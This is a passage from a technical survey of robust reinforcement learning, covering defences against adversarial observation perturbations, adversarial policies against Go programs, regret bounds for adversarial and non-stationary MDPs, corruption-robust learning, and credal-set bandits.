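Nakanishi and colleagues also limit the attacker, penalizing it for departing from uniform random noise. Its best response is then to show each false state $\hat s$ with probability proportional to $e^{-V(s,\hat s)/\alpha}$, where $V(s,\hat s)$ is the agent's value in true state $s$ when it sees $\hat s$, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. If two possible false states are worth 10 and 8 to the agent, the attacker picks the worse one 88% of the time with $\alpha = 1$ and 55% of the time with $\alpha = 10$. A second version mixes uniform noise with the single worst false state found by gradient search. Both versions build on SAC (Soft Actor-Critic), which learns from stored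 experience and includes an entropy bonus.

| Training | Runner: clean | Runner: random noise | Runner: worst attack | Ant: clean | Ant: random noise | Ant: worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 10985 | 6411 | −51 | 6583 | 996 | −1953 |
| SAC with action-change penalty | 6350 | 6127 | 2026 | 6790 | 6117 | 68 |
| Softened attacker | 5881 | 5798 | 3584 | 6719 | 6552 | 2757 |
| Noise plus worst report | 6027 | 5900 | 4647 | 6332 | 5129 | 1487 |

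The new methods needed a million steps on the runner, compared with ten million for ATLA. Robust training reduced the clean return there by about 45%, and plain SAC scored higher than either new method under random noise of the same size as the attacks, so a designer who expects noise rather than an attacker would do better with plain SAC on that task. On the ant, the new methods are the better choice even against noise, because random noise alone nearly ruined the plain policy. The simple penalty was best on the walker, with a worst score of 5180 compared with 4981 for the softened attacker, so no version was best on every task.

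Advis, short for adversarial importance sampling, does without both an attacker and extra value estimates. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, start from runs that the agent has already collected with clean observations. Limits like those in the certified method show how far false observations could shift the policy's output. From these limits the program constructs an approximate worst-case policy $\pi^{\text{wc}}$, which makes better-than-average actions as unlikely as the limits allow and worse ones as likely as they allow. It then estimates what this policy would have earned by reweighting each recorded run $\tau_i$:

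$$\hat J(\pi^{\text{wc}}) = \frac1N \sum_{i=1}^N \left(\prod_t \frac{\pi^{\text{wc}}(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}\right) R(\tau_i).$$

Training then raises this estimate, or reduces its distance from the ordinary return. The product is sensitive to small changes in the probability of each action. If each of 100 actions is only 5% less likely under the worst-case policy, the run's weight falls to $0.95^{100} \approx 0.006$, and a few unusual runs dominate the average. Andam and colleagues therefore use short stretches of each run, estimators with lower variance, and a box that starts small and grows during training. Even with these measures, reweighting can't account for a fall that never happened in the recorded runs, however likely an attack would make it.

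The same researchers' constrained method addresses the choice of $\kappa$, which designers usually settle by trial and error. They state directly how much loss is tolerable, as a share $\eta$ of the current return $J(\pi_k)$:

$$\max_\pi J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J(\pi) - J_{\text{wc}}(\pi) \le \eta\,|J(\pi_k)|.$$

The program estimates the left side of the constraint with bounds like the one above. It raises the weight on robustness when the estimate exceeds the tolerance and lowers the weight otherwise. A fixed penalty is the special case in which the weight stays constant. The analysis also covers Radial, an earlier method that trains against an upper bound on PPO's loss under false observations. The bound derived in this analysis includes the action-change penalty as a second term, which helps explain why adding the penalty to Radial works so well. On the walker, adding it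 raised Radial's worst score from 543 to 3977.

Both 2026 papers tested agents on three of the same tasks against 2,328 learned attackers each, so their results can share one table. The clean return is again listed first, followed by the lowest return under attack.

| Training | Runner | Hopper | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action-change penalty, fixed weight | 4903 / 3796 | 3555 / 1129 | 6129 / 401 |
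| ATLA | 5401 / 343 | 3261 / 869 | 6132 / 222 |
| Advis | 4781 / 4111 | 2600 / 1569 | 4627 / 2155 |
| Constrained, penalty only | 4983 / 4802 | 2276 / 1074 | 5763 / 3866 |
| Constrained, Radial version | 5903 / 3728 | 2617 / 1487 | 5585 / 4644 |

Advis has the best worst-case score on the hopper, and a constrained method has the best on the other two tasks. None of the constrained methods stays within its tolerance on the hopper. The Radial version, for example, had a tolerance of 20% but lost 43% of its return under the strongest attack. Andam and colleagues drop some terms from the bounds and estimate the largest rewards from recent runs, so the constraint guides training but does not guarantee the result.

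### How many attackers is enough?

ATLA without memory had a return of 2213 under attack on the walker in Zhang and colleagues' 2021 tests and 222 in the 2026 tests. The simulator version, the code and the length of training also changed, so the number of attackers may not explain the whole difference. But the number does matter, because adding attackers can only lower the worst score or leave it unchanged. If 1% of attackers can find a serious weakness, the chance that 30 independent attackers all miss it is $0.99^{30}$, or 74%. With 2,328 attackers, the chance is almost zero. Earlier studies used between 30 and about 200.

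Testers also cannot save effort by reusing attackers that worked against earlier defences. Andam and colleagues trained 432 versions of one attack, each with different learning settings, against six defences. The strongest 5% of versions for each defence overlapped little. A new defence may therefore look robust only because the attacker's settings were tuned against an older one.

How agents compare also depends on how their scores are summarized. Among five agents, the one with the best mean score across attackers failed catastrophically against some of them. On the walker, Advis beat the fixed penalty when the comparison covered the strongest 2% of attackers or fewer, but lost when it covered more. A complete sweep for one method on one task took 1,382 processor-hours, and even that can miss a rarer weakness.

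### Opponents that play by the rules

An opponent in a game can change what an agent sees without falsifying its observations, simply by moving its own pieces or body. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) trained opponents of this kind against simulated humanoid robots that had become strong through self-play. The new opponents won reliably with movements that looked random and uncoordinated. The victims resisted much better when the researchers hid the opponent's position from them, so they had been losing because of what they saw, not because the opponent played better. Hiding the position also made the victims weaker against normal opponents.

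Hostile opponents can beat even Go programs that are far stronger than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an opponent that won more than 97% of its games against the program KataGo at superhuman settings. Human amateurs could easily beat this opponent. It won by leading KataGo into serious blunders, and human experts learned to do the same without a computer's help.

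An agent facing one fixed opponent is in an ordinary MDP, as Zhang and colleagues point out, so it can learn to win, but it may still lose to the next opponent. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tried three defences for Go programs: training on hand-made examples of the dangerous positions, repeated rounds of training against new adversaries, and a different kind of neural network. Some stopped the known attacks, but newly trained adversaries defeated all three, mostly with variations on the same basic weakness. Go has exact rules, a perfect simulator and no hidden state, so a physical system with a determined opponent is unlikely to be easier to defend.

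Unfamiliar situations can also arise without an opponent. Wang and Liu (2025), in *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation*, used Overcooked, a game where two cooks make and serve soup. Before play began, they placed up to three objects, such as an onion on a counter, in ways that could occur in normal play. In one kitchen, random placement cut the average score from 400 to 36, and deliberate placement cut it to 5. An agent trained with Radial scored 288 in the normal kitchen, 48 after random placement and 51 after deliberate placement. Its training covered errors of up to 1/255 in each input, a reasonable limit for pixel brightness but hardly relevant to added objects.

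Varied starting positions helped much more. Wang and Liu first trained the agent to behave in altered kitchens roughly as it had in the normal one, so that it would earn some reward there. They then continued reinforcement learning from a mix of normal and altered starts. Scores in the same kitchen rose to 460, 279 and 196. This agent also did better than the original when nothing was out of place.

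### Small errors at every step and broken sensors

The box $B(s)$ models a broken sensor poorly. Suppose a joint's true reading changes by 0.02 per step and the box allows errors of up to 0.15. A stuck sensor is off by 0.02 after one step and 0.10 after five, both inside the box. After ten steps it is off by 0.20, and the worst-case training no longer applies. A sensor that drops to zero leaves the box immediately whenever the true reading is above 0.15. Stuck and dropped sensor faults of these lengths were among those that did so much damage in Dulac-Arnold and colleagues' tests.

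In another respect, the box is too harsh, because it lets an attacker falsify all 111 of the ant's readings at once in the most harmful direction. A loose cable affects only a few readings, and its errors are not chosen to do harm. Widening the box to cover every stuck reading would let every reading take any value, and the best worst-case policy would then ignore its sensors. A set that allows any error in one or two readings and none in the others would describe the fault much better, but these methods train with boxes.

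The way a policy learns to use memory against an attacker may not carry over to sensor faults either. A policy with memory could learn to distrust a sensor that keeps repeating one value, but training against an attacker that picks a new error at every step does little to teach this.

It is not known whether the robustness of the methods above extends to broken sensors, because their main tests use noise and attacks inside the box. This would be easy to test directly by training a policy against bounded attacks, freezing one of its sensors for 1, 10 and 100 steps, and comparing it with an ordinary policy. The indirect evidence is discouraging. Radial's protection carried over poorly to rearranged kitchens, and the runner's robust policies were no better than plain SAC under random noise. Lütjens and colleagues found that the best box size for their vehicle grew in proportion to the size of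 the attack, but found no such relation for random noise.

Their certified rule does suit broken sensors in one respect, because the permitted error can differ between sensors and change while the machine is running. A monitor that detected ten identical readings from one sensor could widen the box for that sensor alone. However, the wider box might again include states whose values the network never learned, and the monitor would still miss a constant offset.

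## Guarantees when rewards or dynamics change arbitrarily

The worst-case methods described so far need a limit on how far a reading, a model or an adversary's force can depart from normal. Online learning, a branch of learning theory, can do without such limits. It assumes no law for how rewards change and, in some versions, none for how the dynamics change either. Its guarantees cover only the agent's regret, which is how far it falls short of a comparison policy facing the same events, and not the return itself. *Relax but stay in control* (2013) recommends this approach for environments too complex to model and for settings with other agents, who may behave irrationally.

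### Two comparison policies

Suppose the agent acts in $T$ episodes, which are separate runs of $H$ steps each. Let $J_t(\pi)$ be the expected return of policy $\pi$ in episode $t$, and $\pi_t$ the policy the agent uses in that episode. Static regret compares the agent with the best single policy in hindsight:

$$R_T = \max_\pi \sum_{t=1}^{T} J_t(\pi) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} J_t(\pi_t).$$

Dynamic regret compares it with the best policy for each episode:

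$$R_T^{\text{dyn}} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \Big[\max_\pi J_t(\pi) - J_t(\pi_t)\Big].$$

For tasks that run without interruption, $T$ counts steps instead.

A courier robot picks one of two routes every day for 1,000 days. The first route pays 1 for the first 500 days and 0 afterwards, and the second does the opposite. Always taking the same route earns 500, so a robot that never leaves the first route has a static regret of 0 but a dynamic regret of 500. A robot that starts on the first route and switches routes after the first day it earns 0 collects 999, so its dynamic regret is 1 and its static regret is −499.

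Dynamic regret is a more demanding measure than static regret. *Dynamic Regret of Online Markov Decision Processes* (2022) points out that any upper bound on it also applies to static regret, and that there may be no single policy that does well throughout. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Control under Time-Varying Dynamics* (2026) rejects static regret for changing environments.

But low dynamic regret is impossible when changes are erratic enough. If a coin toss decides each day which route pays, any robot will on average earn 500 and have a dynamic regret of 500, whatever it does. The better route in hindsight earns about 513, so the static regret is about 13. Static regret here grows in proportion to $\sqrt T$, which is why theorists regard static regret of order $\sqrt T$ as a success. With 100 times as many days, it is 10 times as large, so the regret per day falls to a tenth.

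### Arbitrary rewards with fixed dynamics

Even-Dar, Kakade and Mansour (2009), in *Online Markov Decision Processes*, let the rewards change arbitrarily at every step but kept the transition probabilities fixed and known. One of their examples is a store manager who knows the distribution of demand but not how prices and storage costs will change. After each step, the agent learns what every action in every state would have earned.

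Without states, a simple method called weighted majority is enough. It keeps a weight for each option, chooses options with probabilities proportional to their weights, and updates each weight after seeing the reward $r_t(a)$:

$$w_{t+1}(a) = w_t(a)\,\beta^{\,r_t(a)}, \qquad \beta > 1.$$

With two options and $\beta = 1.1$, an option that has earned 10 more than the other is chosen 72% of the time, and one that has earned 50 more is chosen 99% of the time. With a suitable $\beta$, the regret against the best of $N$ options is of order $\sqrt{T \log N}$.

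An MDP could use the same method with one option per policy, but 100 states with two actions each allow about $10^{30}$ policies. Even-Dar and colleagues instead run a small copy of the method in each state. The copy scores an action by its long-run value $Q_t$, meaning how much more or less than average the agent would earn by taking that action now and following its current policy afterwards. This works because of an identity for the long-run average reward $\rho_t$ under the rewards of step $t$:

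$$\rho_t(\pi) - \rho_t(\pi_t) = \sum_s d_\pi(s)\,\big[Q_t(s,\pi) - Q_t(s,\pi_t)\big].$$

Here $d_\pi(s)$ is the share of time that the comparison policy $\pi$ spends in state $s$. These shares never change because the dynamics and the comparison policy are fixed. The total regret is therefore a weighted average of the regrets in the individual states, so it is small if each of them is small, and it does not grow with the number of states.

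There is still a complication, because the agent's current state depends on the policies it followed earlier. Even-Dar and colleagues assume that the effect of the past fades. For any two distributions $d$ and $d'$ over states, and any policy with transition matrix $P_\pi$,

$$\|dP_\pi - d'P_\pi\|_1 \le e^{-1/\tau}\,\|d - d'\|_1.$$

With a mixing time of $\tau = 10$, each step removes almost 10% of the difference between two starting situations. Weighted majority also changes its probabilities slowly, so the agent's states stay close to those its current policy would produce. Because of both effects, the regret stays at order $\sqrt T$.

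Later work removed several of these assumptions. *Learning in Online MDPs* (2021) extends the $\sqrt T$ rate to a larger class of environments, in which the agent can get from any state to any other but the influence of past states need not fade under every policy. For an agent that sees only the rewards it receives and has to learn the dynamics, *Closing the Horizon Gap in Policy Optimization for Adversarial MDPs* (2026) gives the best known regret as $HS\sqrt{AT}$, up to logarithmic factors, with $S$ states and $A$ actions. The proven lower bound is $H\sqrt{SAT}$, which is smaller by a factor of $\sqrt S$.

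Late rewards also do limited harm. They add a term proportional to $\sqrt D$ to the regret bound, where $D$ is the sum of all the delays. If every reward arrives 100 episodes late over $T$ episodes, $\sqrt D = 10\sqrt T$, and the average regret per episode still goes to zero as $T$ grows. This fits Dulac-Arnold and colleagues' finding that delayed rewards did much less damage than delayed actions.

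### A lock that hides partial progress

When the dynamics can change, the comparison policy no longer spends a fixed share of its time in each state, so the argument above fails. A lock with 20 two-way switches illustrates that the problem itself is hard, and that the failure is not just a gap in the proof. A robot sets the switches one after another and earns a reward of 1 only if all 20 are right. There are $2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576$ possible sequences.

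If a light stays green as long as every switch so far is right and turns red after a mistake, the robot fails at most 20 times, because each failure reveals another correct setting. If the environment instead picks at random, at every step, which colour means "right so far", the light gives the robot no information, and it learns only from the reward at the end. Trying one sequence after another, it needs about 524,000 attempts on average. The fixed policy that enters the correct sequence earns 1 every time, so each failure adds 1 to the regret.

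Tian, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games*, used a lock of this kind to prove that, for some sequence of environments, any algorithm has a static regret of at least order

$$\min\big\{\sqrt{2^H T},\; T\big\}.$$

The regret therefore grows in proportion to $T$ until the number of episodes reaches about $2^H$. If $H = 20$, running that many episodes at one per minute takes two years. An opponent in a two-player game can produce the same changes with only four actions per step, provided the agent cannot see which action the opponent took.

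When both rewards and dynamics can change arbitrarily between episodes, the minimum regret depends heavily on how much the agent observes. *Online Learning in MDPs with Partially Adversarial Transitions and Losses* (Schlisselberg, Lancewicki and Mansour, 2026) derives this minimum for several kinds of feedback. The last two columns apply the paper's formulas to 10 states and two actions, leaving out constant factors.

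| What the agent sees after an episode | Minimum regret | With $H = 20$ | With $H = 40$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| All rewards and all transition probabilities | $\sqrt{H^3 S T \log A}$ | $235\sqrt T$ | $666\sqrt T$ |
| Its own rewards and all transition probabilities | $\sqrt{H^3 S A T}$ | $400\sqrt T$ | $1{,}131\sqrt T$ |
| Only its own states, actions and rewards | $\sqrt{A^H S T}$ | $3{,}238\sqrt T$ | $3{,}300{,}000\sqrt T$ |

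Only the bound in the last row grows exponentially with the length of the episode. That row describes a deployed robot, because the robot observes where its own action led but not where other actions would have led under the same conditions.

These figures compare the agent with policies that look only at the current state. When dynamics change between episodes, a policy with memory can do better. If the floor is wet on some days and dry on others, a robot that slips on its first step should walk carefully for the rest of the day. Wang, Ji and colleagues (2026) proved in *Minimax Optimal Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* that the best policy must in general use the history. They gave an algorithm whose regret against history-dependent policies is of order $\sqrt{(SA)^H T}$, and proved that no algorithm can improve on this rate. The regret per episode eventually goes to zero, even under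 completely arbitrary dynamics, but the number of episodes needed grows in proportion to $(SA)^H$, which is about $10^{12}$ for the 20-switch lock with its two colours.

### Too much to compute

An agent that learns all the transition probabilities after each episode avoids the exponential regret, but computation is still a problem. The method in the first row of the table runs weighted majority over all policies, and with 20 steps, 10 states and two actions there are $2^{200}$ policies.

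Abbasi-Yadkori, Bartlett and colleagues (2013) showed in *Online Learning in Markov Decision Processes with Adversarially Chosen Transition Probability Distributions* that probably no fast algorithm achieves low regret when an adversary chooses the transition probabilities. An earlier proof of hardness contained an error. Their proof uses a problem called learning parity with noise, in which a learner must predict whether a secret set of positions in a string of $n$ bits contains an odd number of ones, but some of the answers it learns from are wrong. The best known algorithm takes $2^{O(n/\log n)}$ time, and cryptographers have built encryption schemes on the problem's difficulty. The proof turns each string into a network of paths and the answer into the loss of the final step, so any fast algorithm with low regret on these networks would also solve the parity problem.

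The result holds only when both the network and the costs change arbitrarily. If the costs follow a fixed distribution, or only the costs change, fast algorithms with low regret exist. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues also give a fast algorithm for arbitrary costs when the networks come from a small collection, and its regret is proportional to the number of different networks.

They obtain a $\sqrt T$ guarantee for arbitrary dynamics as well, by assuming that the past fades under every policy and every transition model the environment may use. If the rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the agent competes with $N$ policies, its expected regret over $T$ steps is at most

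$$(4 + 2\tau^2)\sqrt{T \log N} + \log N.$$

For 1,000 policies, a million steps and $\tau = 5$, the bound is about 142,000, or 0.14 per step. For $\tau = 50$ it is 13 million, more than the agent could lose. The lock violates the assumption because one wrong switch ruins the rest of the attempt. The agent also has to see the full transition model after every step, which is not available on a real machine.

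### A budget for total change

Most researchers who want guarantees for changing dynamics limit how much change there can be. Cheung, Simchi-Levi and Zhu (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning for Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes*, add up the largest change in any reward and in any transition distribution from each step to the next:

$$B = \sum_{t=1}^{T-1} \Big( \max_{s,a} |r_{t+1}(s,a) - r_t(s,a)| + \max_{s,a} \|P_{t+1}(\cdot \mid s,a) - P_t(\cdot \mid s,a)\|_1 \Big).$$

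The change allowed by the budget $B$ can come in one sudden break or in many tiny steps. The algorithm estimates the environment from only the last $W$ observations. Suppose each observation has noise with a standard deviation of 1 and the true mean rises by 0.001 per step. The average of the last $W$ observations then has a noise error of about $1/\sqrt W$ and lags the true mean by about $0.0005\,W$. The sum of these two errors is smallest at $W = 100$, where it is 0.15.

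Forgetting old data is not enough in an MDP. Suppose a ferry's left dock was closed last week and its right dock is closed this week, and the agent tried the left one last week and the right one this week. From its pooled data, the agent would conclude that nobody can cross the river, though one dock was always open. Cheung and colleagues prove that pooling data in this way can make states look far harder to reach than they ever were. They therefore have the agent consider more models than the data require, including some in which crossing is easier, and act on the most favourable one. Robust planning does the reverse and acts on the least favourable model.

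The dynamic regret is then of order

$$D\,B^{1/4}\,S^{2/3}A^{1/2}\,T^{3/4},$$

where the diameter $D$ is the longest expected time the agent needs to get from one state to another by the best route. An extra layer that tunes $W$ during operation achieves the same rate without knowing $B$. If $B$ stays fixed, the average regret goes to zero, but if the environment keeps changing at a constant rate, $B$ grows with $T$ and the bound guarantees nothing in the long run. It is also weak for short runs. With 10 states, two actions, $D = 10$ and $B = 1$, it exceeds the largest possible regret until about 19 million steps have passed, even without the constants and logarithms it leaves out.

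Wei and Luo (2021), in *Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning without Prior Knowledge*, improved the rate. Their method runs copies of an ordinary learning algorithm over periods of different lengths, and restarts from scratch when the rewards contradict what an unchanging environment would produce. In most of the settings they consider, the dynamic regret is of order

$$\min\big\{\sqrt{LT},\; \Delta^{1/3}\,T^{2/3}\big\},$$

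where $L$ is the number of changes and $\Delta$ their total size. The method needs to know neither. For a hundred changes in a million rounds, the first term is 10,000, or 1% of the rounds.

*Is Prior-Free Black-Box Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning Feasible?* (2024) found that the method's test for change, which is meant to trigger restarts, does not do so in runs of realistic length, so the method behaves much like one that restarts at random. In simulations with slot machines whose odds changed abruptly, algorithms with a dedicated change detector did far better.

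An agent can also miss an improvement that it never encounters, like the shortcut across the safe lava in Balloch's grid world. In *Variance-Aware Non-Stationary Bandits*, Zhang (2026) showed that, in problems without states, an agent must occasionally check for such improvements even when rewards have no noise. Without noise, an agent that knows how much change to expect can keep these checks to a minimum. A single policy that must handle any amount of change will have higher regret than that agent for some amount, by a factor of order $(T/A)^{1/4}$, where $T$ is the number of rounds and $A$ is the number of actions. This factor is about 10 for two actions and 20,000 rounds.

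### A few corrupted episodes or steps

A service that works normally except for occasional bad periods has one stable model with interruptions, rather than a model that drifts. Lykouris, Simchowitz and colleagues (2019), in *Corruption-robust exploration in episodic reinforcement learning*, introduced a setting for this case, in which an adversary can replace the rewards and dynamics in a limited number of episodes. False transitions make the problem harder than false rewards alone because they mislead the agent about everything that follows. Chen, Du and Jamieson (2021), in *Improved Corruption Robust Algorithms for Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a better algorithm but note that its exploration routine is computationally inefficient.

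According to Schlisselberg and colleagues' review, later algorithms reach a regret of order

$$\sqrt T + C$$

against the best policy for the uncorrupted model, where $C$ is the total corruption of rewards and transitions, and no algorithm can achieve a better rate. Leaving out the other factors, 50 corrupted episodes in 10,000 give a regret of $100 + 50 = 150$, or 1.5% of the episodes. With 1,000 corrupted episodes, it is 1,100. If one episode in ten is always bad, the average regret never falls below a tenth however long the agent learns. The bound thus protects what the agent learns from rare faults, but not its performance while they last.

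This leaves out a machine with one permanently unreliable part. A gripper that behaves unpredictably in every episode makes $C$ proportional to $T$, even if everything else works. Schlisselberg and colleagues allow arbitrary dynamics at a fixed set of $\Lambda$ steps in each episode and require stable dynamics at the others. Their algorithm separates what happens at the unreliable steps from how the robot can continue after each possible outcome. The ways to continue stay the same from episode to episode, so the agent can learn them, and much of the argument for fixed dynamics applies again.

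If the unreliable steps follow one another, the regret against policies without memory is of order

$$H\sqrt{S^3 A^{\Lambda+1}\,T}.$$

With four actions and one unreliable step, the factor $A^{\Lambda+1}$ is 16, whereas with 20 arbitrary steps it is $4^{20}$, or about $10^{12}$. Only the number of steps the fault affects matters, not the size of the fault. If the agent does not know which steps are unreliable, the regret grows with $T^{2/3}$ instead of $\sqrt T$. This result is among the most useful for real irregularities, but the algorithm behind the formula is too slow for large problems, and faults that can occur at any step are still hard to handle.

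### Disasters that low regret allows

Regret is a sum over the whole run, so it doesn't depend on when the losses occur. A robot with a regret of 100 over 10,000 episodes may have lost 0.01 in each, or it may have failed completely in each of the first hundred.

Low regret can even require dangerous experiments. Suppose a plant controller has a procedure that always earns 0.5 and a new one that either always earns 1 or floods the plant. If the new procedure earns 1, a controller that never tries it has a regret of $0.5\,T$ after $T$ steps. Any algorithm whose average regret goes to zero in both cases must therefore try the new procedure.

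The bounds also assume rewards within a fixed range, usually 0 to 1. If a flood gives a reward of −1,000, the range grows to 1,001 and a bound of $\sqrt T$ becomes $1{,}001\sqrt T$. The larger bound guarantees an average regret below 1, the maximum reward per step in normal operation, only after about a million steps.

Every guarantee in this section assumes that the agent can recover from a mistake. In episodic settings, each episode starts afresh. Without episodes, the guarantees assume either that the effects of past actions fade or that every state remains reachable. Suppose a robot must choose between two identical doors, one leading to a room that gives a reward of 1 per step forever and the other to a pit with no reward and no exit. Whichever door it prefers, its expected regret is at least $T/2$ in one of the two possible arrangements, and learning cannot reduce this because the robot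 cannot leave the pit. If the pit has an exit that takes 1,000 steps to reach, Cheung and colleagues' bound applies again, but with $D = 1{,}000$ the example above needs about $2 \times 10^{15}$ steps, instead of 19 million, before the bound becomes informative.

Broken sensors also remain a problem, because the algorithms assume that the agent sees the true state. If a designer instead defines the state as whatever the sensors report, a fault changes how the reported states follow one another, and the agent faces arbitrary dynamics, much like the robot with the useless light.

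The assumptions fit best where decisions are frequent, each one matters little and the effects of mistakes fade quickly. Cheung and colleagues mention bidding for advertisements, ride-sharing and inventory control. Even there, low regret only means that the agent does nearly as well as the policy it is compared with. If every fixed policy fails in 30% of episodes, an agent with no static regret may fail that often too.

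Regret is misleading against a hostile or adaptive opponent because it usually compares policies on the same sequence of events, as if the opponent would have done the same whatever the agent did. Suppose two shops each set a high or a low price every day. The agent earns 3 if both prices are high, 1 if both are low, 4 if only its own price is low and 0 if only the rival's is. The rival starts high and then copies the agent's price from the day before. An agent that always sets a low price earns 1 a day after the first day. No fixed policy would have done better against the rival's actual prices, so the agent's regret is zero. But if the agent had always set a high price, the rival would have followed and the agent would have earned 3 a day.

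Tian and colleagues measure regret against a weaker benchmark, the return the agent could guarantee against the most harmful opponent. They prove that an agent can achieve regret of order $T^{2/3}$ relative to this benchmark in zero-sum games. In the price example, the guaranteed return is also just 1 a day.

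## Models that use sets of probabilities instead of one distribution

A benchmark that assumes the most harmful opponent possible, like the one Tian and colleagues used, is too pessimistic for most machines. A rival shop may set any price, but a parcel's weight does not change in response to the robot lifting it. Most real environments have both regular and unpredictable parts. For example, an engineer can measure how a robot's motors respond, but not how the people around it will behave. Some researchers therefore describe the regular part of an environment with ordinary probabilities and leave the rest open by allowing a set of distributions instead of one. The agent prepares for the worst distribution in the set, as in a robust MDP, but it can also learn from experience which set is right.

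### Knight's distinction and Ellsberg's urns

In 1921 Frank Knight distinguished risk, where the probabilities are known, from what economists now call Knightian uncertainty (Raginsky and Nedić, 2013, *Online Discrete Optimization in Social Networks in the Presence of Knightian Uncertainty*). In the 1940s the statistician Abraham Wald proposed choosing the decision with the best worst case, a rule that needs no probabilities for the unknown facts.

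Daniel Ellsberg gave the best-known argument that people treat known and unknown probabilities differently. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) works through his example. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. A bet pays \$100 if a ball drawn from a given urn has a given colour. People usually value bets on red and black equally within each urn, but they value both bets on the unknown urn less than either bet on the known one.

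No single probability explains this. If $q$ is the probability of drawing red from the unknown urn, the two bets are worth $100q$ and $100(1-q)$ dollars, which add to \$100, so they cannot both be worth less than \$50. If $q$ can instead be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6, and the person values each bet at its lowest expected payoff over that range, both are worth \$40.

People behave this way, but that does not prove they should. Someone who can choose the colour by coin toss has an expected payoff of \$50 whatever the second urn contains, so they have no reason to pay less for a bet on it. The philosopher Isaac Levi named credal sets, and Peter Walley built a general theory of probability around them. The strongest case for the decision rule itself comes from Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler, who derived it in 1989 from axioms about preferences. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*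 (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) calls these axioms natural.

### Credal sets and lower expectations

For a credal set $K$ (a closed convex set of distributions), the lower expectation of a reward $f$ is its mean under the least favourable member:

$$\underline{\mathbb{E}}_K[f] = \min_{P \in K} \mathbb{E}_P[f].$$

Under maximin expected utility, the agent chooses the action with the highest lower expectation. Requiring the set to be convex does not affect this choice, because the mean of a mixture of two distributions lies between their means, so including the mixture never changes the lower expectation.

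Suppose one slot machine arm pays 1 with probability 0.5. A second arm pays 1 with a probability that can change before each pull to any value from 0.3 to 0.9, and the model does not specify how that value is chosen. A Bayesian with a uniform prior over the range prefers the second arm because its expected payoff is 0.6. Under the worst-case rule, the first arm is better because 0.5 is higher than 0.3. Under minimax regret, the second arm is better because its expected payoff is at most 0.2 per pull below the first arm's, while the first arm's can be 0.4 below the second's.

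An agent can also combine sets with ordinary probabilities. Suppose it has good reason to believe that the second arm's range is 0.3 to 0.9 with probability 0.3, and 0.6 to 0.9 with probability 0.7. The lower expectation is then

$$0.3 \times 0.3 + 0.7 \times 0.6 = 0.51,$$

and the second arm wins narrowly. If the agent has no basis for the weights 0.3 and 0.7, it takes the minimum over both ranges, which is 0.3, and picks the first. Aryal and colleagues call these two ways of combining sets a classical and a Knightian mixture. The method is therefore pessimistic only about quantities for which the designer declines to give probabilities.

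### Learning which set is true

Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, point out that most work on learning in robust MDPs starts with a given set of models around a nominal model and trains on data from the nominal one. This suits a robot that trains in a good simulator, but not an agent that must learn from the real environment.

They and Kosoy study a different problem, now usually called a robust bandit. The agent starts with a class of hypotheses, each of which assigns a credal set to every action. One hypothesis, $h^*$, is true, but the agent does not know which. In each round the agent picks an action $x_t$, nature picks any distribution from the true set $h^*(x_t)$, and the agent sees an outcome $y_t$ drawn from that distribution. The reward $r(x_t, y_t)$ is a known function of the action and the outcome. Nature's choices may depend on the full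 history, so users or rivals may adapt to the agent as long as the resulting distributions stay within the set.

The benchmark is what an agent that knew the true hypothesis could guarantee per round:

$$V^* = \max_x \min_{P \in h^*(x)} \mathbb{E}_{y \sim P}[r(x,y)], \qquad R_T = T\,V^* - \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^T r(x_t, y_t)\Big].$$

This regret is easier to keep low than regret against the best fixed policy in hindsight, because it doesn't penalize the agent for missing a pattern that nature was free to break. Appel and Kosoy note that it avoids the exponential regret that Tian and colleagues proved with their lock.

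Suppose there are only two hypotheses about the two arms above. In one, the second arm's range is 0.3 to 0.9, so $V^* = 0.5$, and in the other it is 0.6 to 0.9, so $V^* = 0.6$. A sensible agent starts with the second arm and stays until its average reward falls clearly below 0.6, which rules out the narrower range. If the wider range is correct but nature gives a reward of 0.8 every time, the agent stays and earns far more than its benchmark. An adversarial nature could instead give rewards of 0.9 for a thousand pulls and 0.3 afterwards. The average would then fall to 0.6 only after another thousand pulls, when the agent has earned about 1,200, compared with a benchmark of 1,000.

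Appel and Kosoy state this more generally. If an agent has low regret for every hypothesis in its class, its average reward approaches or exceeds the best guarantee from any of those hypotheses that is true of the environment. The agent therefore benefits when the environment is more favorable than the worst case, provided that some hypothesis in the class describes what makes it favorable.

### What the theorems assume and prove

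Kosoy's leading example is a town that sets its traffic lights once a day. Residents of one neighbourhood drive to either the beach or the cinema. The expected total number of these trips is constant but unknown. The split between the two roads depends on the weather, the films and the lights themselves, and the model does not specify it. Suppose one setting gives average waits of 10 seconds on the beach road and 30 on the cinema road, while another gives 22 seconds on both. With an even split, the first setting is better, with an average wait of 20 seconds compared with 22. In the worst case, everyone goes to the cinema and the second setting is better, with an average wait of 22 seconds compared with 30.

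The IUCB algorithm keeps a list of hypotheses that the data have not ruled out. It picks the one with the highest guaranteed reward, plays that hypothesis's best action repeatedly, and narrows the list once it has enough outcomes. It therefore assumes the best case for anything it can learn, such as the total number of trips, and the worst case for anything it cannot, such as the split.

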